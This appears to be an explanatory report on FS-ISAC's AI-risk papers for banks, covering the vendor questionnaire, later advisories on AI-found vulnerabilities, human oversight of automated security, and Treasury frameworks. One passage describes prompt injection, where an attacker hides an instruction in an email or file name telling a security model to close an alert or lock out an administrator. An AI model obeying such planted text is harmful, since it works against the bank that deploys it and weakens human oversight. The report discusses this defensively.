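By default, the guide adds questions about data retention at Level 3, which looks too high. A bank that puts confidential data into prompts may need only a Level 2 plan, but how long the vendor keeps those prompts is among the first things it should ask. Such a bank would do well to move the retention questions to Level 2.

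### What the highest-score rule does

Suppose a bank wants a tool that summarises public news for its traders. The tool handles no confidential data and is not connected to other systems, so the bank scores four domains at 1. The traders would depend on it every morning, so business resiliency gets a 3. Under the workbook's rule, the highest score determines the plan, so the tool gets Level 3, even though its average score of 1.4 would suggest a light check.

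The rule prevents four low scores from hiding one serious risk. US federal agencies use the same principle, known as the high water mark, to categorise their information systems. But the rule also gives the news tool the same plan as a product that scores 3 in every domain. Of the 243 possible combinations of scores, one leads to Level 1, 31 to Level 2 and 211 to Level 3. Real purchases are not spread evenly over these combinations, but a cautious scorer will still reach Level 3 most of the time, so the levels will save little effort.

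The plan is also the same whichever domain received the high score. The bank in the example is worried about an outage, but most of the subjects added at Level 3 concern data and security, and none of the seven categories is devoted to continuity of service. The bank would have to add its own questions about backup arrangements and recovery times or rely on its ordinary vendor review to cover them.

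The vendor's answers do not produce a risk rating. According to the guide, firms differ in size, complexity and tolerance for risk, so each should apply its own method. A later version may try to quantify the risks. The reasoning is sound for a large bank that already rates its suppliers, and a single score could imply false precision, but leaving out a rating is less helpful to a small firm. The guide offers the workbook as a "complete process" for organisations with modest due diligence, and these are the firms least likely to have their own rating method. A short list of answers that should stop a purchase would have helped them.

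### What a bank can verify

The questionnaire records what a vendor says about itself, and the guide leaves the firm to assess the answers with due care. One of the guide's sources, the US regulators' 2023 guidance on third parties, is more specific about evidence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance suggests reviewing audited accounts, independent reports on a vendor's controls, certifications, and the results of security and continuity tests. A bank should also check that a report or certificate covers the service it is buying.

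Evidence of this kind can support answers about security configuration, change management and recovery from outages. A bank can test some other things itself, for example by running the product on its own documents and counting the errors, or by attempting prompt injection. It is much less able to confirm what data went into a model, whether the vendor deletes prompts, or whether someone has planted a backdoor. For these it depends largely on the contract. *Responsible AI Principles* recommends contracts that spell out the vendor's responsibilities, which gives the bank a remedy if an answer turns out to be false but does not help it check the answer.

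Vendors may also refuse to answer. The 2023 guidance tells banks to document what they could not find out, then look for other information, add controls or consider another supplier. That last option is often unrealistic for AI, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026). The association, which represents retail banks, wrote the report with three other industry groups after a round table that included banks, AI and cloud providers, and current and former regulators. The report found that banks often lack the bargaining power to obtain information or audit rights from the few companies that supply advanced models and cloud computing. Even a cooperative vendor may be unable to explain fully how its model came to behave as it does. The groups have an interest in stressing the difficulty, because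 they want examiners to stop criticising banks for missing information that no vendor will provide, but the small number of suppliers is not in dispute.

The report also questions how much a check before purchase can achieve, because vendors update AI models continuously. FS-ISAC's guide calls the workbook's final report a "point-in-time" record and recommends that each firm repeat the assessment at intervals it chooses. The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners favour continuous monitoring but acknowledge that the tools for it are immature. They also want "circuit breakers", meaning controls and contractual rights that let a bank isolate a failing system and switch to another provider or to manual work. For the traders' news tool, a tested fallback would be more useful than most of the additional answers at Level 3.

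Another proposal is a "common app", a standard set of vendor questions that regulators would accept as basic due diligence, so that vendors would not have to answer much the same questions for every bank. FS-ISAC's workbook could be a starting point, but its flexibility is an obstacle. Any firm can remove questions from any level, so a completed Level 3 plan at one bank may cover less than a Level 2 plan at another.

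In September 2026 four US agencies proposed replacing the 2023 guidance behind the workbook with a text that would move away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches", as Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities. The agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and plan to withdraw the 2023 text once the new one is final. Some banks at the round table had feared such a change, because they cite the detailed wording of the 2023 guidance when a vendor resists their questions. If the final version is more general, banks will have less official text to cite when a vendor declines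 to fill in FS-ISAC's questionnaire.

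## Reception and FS-ISAC's later advice

### Press coverage and the claim to be first

The most substantial article on the six papers appeared in Insurance Journal, which interviewed Silverman. It opens with harms that customers might notice, such as a mortgage decision based on biased output, and only later turns to cyberattacks. It reported that criminals were using AI in finance "in a fairly limited way". The examples were phishing emails refined with tools like ChatGPT, and fake audio that had tricked customers into transferring money. Bloomberg Law's *Deepfakes, Bias No Excuse to Skip AI Benefit, Finance Firms Told* (2024), whose headline emphasizes the benefits, opens with the same text, so the two count as one piece of reporting.

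Other outlets relied on the press release. FST, an Australian trade publication, reworked it into an article about AI's net benefits and its usefulness against hackers. FutureCIO's *FS-ISAC releases guidance on AI risks for the financial industry* is close to a reprint, and Cybersecurity Asia labelled its version a press release. Insurance Journal, FST and FutureCIO quote only Silverman and Dynkin, so readers learn little from their articles about what banks thought of the papers.

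FST and FutureCIO also repeated FS-ISAC's claim that the papers were the first of their kind, although finance already had guidance on AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. In the United States, the Federal Housing Finance Agency published a bulletin on managing AI risk in 2022. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 that expects insurers to have a written AI programme. In February 2024, the same month as the FS-ISAC papers, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry body for protecting critical infrastructure, published a report on AI in cybersecurity and fraud.

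FS-ISAC's claim is therefore wrong about AI guidance in general. It is more plausible if limited to practical security advice on generative AI that staff of financial firms wrote and that came with a threat taxonomy and a vendor workbook.

### Evidence of use

The clearest official recognition came a month after the release, in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), a report based on 42 interviews with financial firms, technology companies and others. The Treasury wrote that FS-ISAC's vendor guide and workbook "may be helpful" to firms dealing with suppliers of generative AI. The endorsement was mild and only one sentence long, but it brought the workbook to the attention of the whole sector. In the same passage, the Treasury suggests asking vendors to give notice when they change an AI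 system. FS-ISAC's workbook places change management questions in Level 3 by default, so a bank following this advice would need to move them to a lower level.

The taxonomy had less success. The people interviewed by the U.S. Department of the Treasury could not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant, and they all wanted a common vocabulary. The Treasury responded with a glossary based on two NIST documents, though it may have had no time to consider the taxonomy, which was only weeks old. But a year later, the working group wrote in FS-ISAC's *Charting the Course of AI Risk* (2025) that the sector had no universally accepted frameworks for AI risks and controls. The group had evidently not yet met its goal of standardising the sector's terms.

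The papers have also circulated outside finance. Health-ISAC, the health sector's information sharing centre, announced in *H-ISAC TLP White FS-ISAC Artificial Intelligence White Paper Series September 9, 2025* (2025) that it had added all six, along with a later FS-ISAC paper, to its members' document library. This fits the group's view that much of its advice applies to other sectors. In Japan, the consultancy PwC published a column on the group's findings, and FS-ISAC links to it in *AI Utilization and Risk Management in Financial Services*.

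None of this shows that a bank has sent the questionnaire to a vendor. The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners were still asking for a standard set of vendor questions in 2026, which suggests that the workbook had not become that standard. Individual banks may well use parts of it, since FS-ISAC designed it for firms to adapt and merge into their existing procedures. A bank that did so would have no reason to announce it.

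### New papers instead of revised ones

Silverman told Insurance Journal that he expected the papers to change with the technology and provide an industry standard. FS-ISAC's publication list, which includes its work from 2025, still has the 2024 papers, with none marked as revised. The group has instead published new papers on narrower subjects.

In January 2025, FS-ISAC's *More Opportunity, Less Risk* referred readers to *Adversarial AI Frameworks* for a detailed account of the risks of language models, which kept the older paper's ratings in circulation. Ten months earlier, Carlini and colleagues had disproved the older paper's reason for rating model theft low.

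*More Opportunity, Less Risk* is about data governance, meaning the rules and records that determine who may use which data for what. It has eight steps, which FS-ISAC (2025) also set out in its announcement:

1. Identify the risks and decide who is responsible for them.
2. Set criteria for choosing data.
3. Keep an inventory of data lineage, which is a record of where data came from and what has happened to it.
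4. Restrict access to training data, models and their output.
5. Protect customers' data, for example with encryption.
6. Write test plans with baselines for comparison.
7. Keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in models.
8. Require vendors to be open about how they store the firm's data.

The 2024 controls for data exposure mostly guard against data leaving the bank, but the newer paper gives more attention to data reaching the wrong people inside it. Suppose a bank lets a model look up passages in a collection of research documents before answering. A coarse-grained control checks only whether an employee may use the collection, while a fine-grained control checks each fact in the answer and removes any that the employee is not allowed to see. Fine-grained control is safer when a collection mixes public market research with confidential work, but according to the paper it needs custom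 software, which a small bank may be unable to afford.

Lineage matters when a customer asks a bank to delete personal data. The bank must trace everywhere it has used the data, which is harder with a recorded phone call than with a database entry. The group recommends tagging text from such calls with the customer's name. It also warns that approving a dataset for one purpose should not count as approving it for another.

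*Charting the Course*, titled *The Future State of Generative AI* on its inside pages, followed in March 2025. FS-ISAC (2025) presented it as an "all-hazards" approach for leaders. The paper divides an AI project into five phases of growing uncertainty, from estimating costs and benefits to asking whether the process will still work after the technology changes. It ends with eight questions, such as whether the firm has an "AI champion" to keep track of its projects and how it finds "shadow AI", systems that staff use without approval.

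These questions are useful for a board discussion but contain little that a security team could apply. Some of the paper's description of AI also became outdated quickly. The paper says that AI systems lack "autonomous agency" and can only wait for human prompts, although it predicts that more independent systems will spread later.

FS-ISAC has also published *Define the Role, Limit the Risk*, on roles and responsibilities in the use of AI, and two papers that make up a deepfake threat taxonomy. One covers risks to organisations and the controls for them. The other covers threats to detection models and to watermarks, which are signals in media that help identify its origin. The 2024 taxonomy had treated deepfakes as one of fifteen threats.

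### From malicious code to vulnerability discovery

In 2024 the group rated AI-written malicious code a low risk and said attackers still needed technical skill. Many of the people the U.S. Department of the Treasury interviewed similarly expected AI to help mainly with less sophisticated malware at first. Most representatives of financial firms said successful attacks so far had relied on social engineering and false identities.

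But the Treasury's report also warned that attackers could use AI to find flaws in software or systems faster than firms could patch them. A low rating for writing malicious code did not cover that danger, because an attacker who can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software may need very little code to exploit it. In March 2025, FS-ISAC still described AI as able to strengthen or speed up existing cyber threats but not yet to invent new ones.

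The tone of FS-ISAC's advice changed on 19 April 2026 with *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), an advisory to the whole sector. Recent announcements about the most advanced AI models prompted the advisory. These models could find vulnerabilities and combine several into one working attack. The advisory names no model and describes no attack on a bank. It says that criminals did not yet have the new capabilities and that nobody knew how long this would last. ABA Banking Journal's *FS-ISAC releases advisory on hardening cybersecurity from AI* (2026) likewise reported worries about what new models would be able to do.

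Most of the nine recommended actions are familiar security work done much faster. Firms should fix known vulnerabilities at once, starting with systems that face the internet, even if this delays new products. They should replace software that its maker no longer supports and keep a live inventory of their systems and suppliers. They should also use the AI models already available to look for flaws in their own code.

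A larger change concerns which flaws to fix first. Banks have commonly ranked flaws by a standard severity score and by whether anybody has exploited them. That made sense when an attacker had to spend days or weeks developing each attack and so chose targets carefully. With AI, even the flaws a bank ranks lowest may be worth attacking. FS-ISAC tells firms to assume that attackers are exploiting every vulnerability or soon will be.

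The advisory favours prevention because AI-assisted attacks can move faster than a human response team, so a plan that starts when an analyst notices an intruder may start too late. Dividing a network into sealed segments limits the damage even if the attacker uses an unknown flaw and nobody is watching. FS-ISAC calls this "exploit prevention", although much of it is containment after an attack has succeeded. FS-ISAC also accepts that cutting off part of a network quickly may interrupt services to customers.

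The updated edition of FS-ISAC's *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* is stricter in several places. It lists twelve actions and draws on the experience of member firms with access to the most advanced models.

| Subject | April 2026 | Updated edition |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a vulnerability | Days, not weeks | Hours or days, depending on exposure and risk |
| Oldest acceptable software | Two major versions behind | One major version behind |
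| Open-source software | Wait before adopting new software | Also keep an inventory of all components and replace abandoned ones |
| High-risk accounts | No separate action | Individual accounts, time-limited access and rapid withdrawal of stolen credentials |
| AI agents (systems that carry out tasks) | General guardrails with human oversight | No credentials for the model, and human approval of consequential actions |

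FS-ISAC advises firms to install fixes within hours but to wait before adopting new open-source software, in case it contains a flaw or something malicious. These recommendations can conflict, because a fix for an open-source program often arrives as a new version of that program. Banks need a way to tell urgent repairs from optional upgrades, and the advisory does not provide one.

The pace will also be difficult for small firms. Automated testing of every code change and a real-time inventory require staff and money that a credit union may not have, and the advisory has no reduced version.

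By December 2026 the concern had spread to cryptography. ABA Banking Journal reported that three US federal agencies had warned that the mathematical ability of new models had "real implications" for the systems that protect communications. The twelve actions do not include replacing encryption, but FS-ISAC has separate papers on moving to quantum-resistant methods.

### How much a person should approve

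In its 2024 overview, FS-ISAC called human validation of AI output "highly effective". Some people who defend financial networks have since challenged the advice to leave the action to a person.

One of them is Jon Brickey, a senior vice president at Mastercard, which had staff in the working group in 2024. The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in Financial Services* (2026) summarises his presentation to the alliance's board in July. A human reviews every vulnerability that Mastercard identifies in its testing with advanced models. Brickey argued that "we lose the race — arithmetically" if that remains the method.

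For example, if models find 100 flaws a day and reviewers can check 20, the backlog grows by 80 a day. Hiring more reviewers helps for a while, but a better model can suddenly increase the number of findings. Brickey gave no figures for Mastercard, so his account does not show how close the company is to such a backlog. The summary is part of a project that, according to the alliance's president, Larry Clinton, collects the experience of security chiefs in five sectors to support a new approach to policy. The testimony is therefore informed, but it comes from an organisation that is promoting a policy.

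Brickey did not propose removing people altogether, either. The Internet Security Alliance describes a gradual approach in which firms start with human review of important decisions and give machines more authority only as evidence supports it. That evidence includes tests, monitoring and records that let someone reconstruct a decision later.

The case for human oversight is strongest where a model can act on a bank's systems. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* warns that a model without oversight is exposed to prompt injection, which could create new incidents. Prompt injection is likely in security work because a model that investigates attacks has to read material attackers wrote. An intruder could hide an instruction in an email or a file name telling the model to close the alert or lock out an administrator.

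People also need practice responding to alerts. FS-ISAC predicted in *Charting the Course* that better filtering would give employees less of this practice, so much of it would come during a crisis. Review adds delay but little safety when reviewers approve hundreds of findings a day without reading them, and the same paper warns that AI can speed up a process until review becomes minimal.

FS-ISAC's updated advisory recommends that firms automate the testing, approval and release of software fixes where possible, and let AI trigger containment when the signs of an attack are clear. It is more cautious about AI agents. It says that ordinary software should check permissions and carry out the approved action, so that the model never holds a password, and that a person must approve any action that is external, destructive, financial or otherwise consequential.

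The boundary between automatic containment and consequential action is still unclear. Disconnecting a payment server could count as either. Freezing a large transfer, which the group gave as an example of fraud detection in 2024, is plainly financial. A sensible test would be how easily the bank can undo the action. A system could briefly hold a transfer by itself, then leave a person to cancel or release it. It could also disconnect one laptop without approval, but not the server that processes wages.

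### Official frameworks for finance

Public bodies have also produced guidance. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, encouraged governments to monitor AI and address the cyber risks it may create. A more detailed set of documents came from the United States on 19 February 2026.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announced a shared AI Lexicon and a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. A partnership of regulators and the FSSCC developed both. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, is credited as a co-author of the framework. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 100 financial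 institutions took part. The framework has 230 control objectives and is far more detailed than *Adversarial AI Frameworks*, which has 18 rated rows.

ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) reported the release of four more resources in March, including material on identity and authentication. These complete the set of six.

The Treasury's announcement describes the framework as an adaptation of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and does not mention FS-ISAC. Both February documents address gaps the department had listed in March 2024, when it called for a common vocabulary and a version of NIST's framework adapted for finance. The Lexicon covers much of what the working group wanted its taxonomy to cover, but it has the backing of the Treasury and the participation of regulators.

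Neither document is binding, but in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), ZwillGen expects them to become an important reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations. A bank explaining its AI controls to an examiner would therefore do better to use the Treasury's terms than FS-ISAC's. The announcement does not withdraw or replace the 2024 papers, and a bank can still use FS-ISAC's vendor questions and sample staff rules within the newer framework.

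The Cyber Risk Institute has asked the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, to cite the framework alongside NIST's in the board's final report on sound practices for AI.
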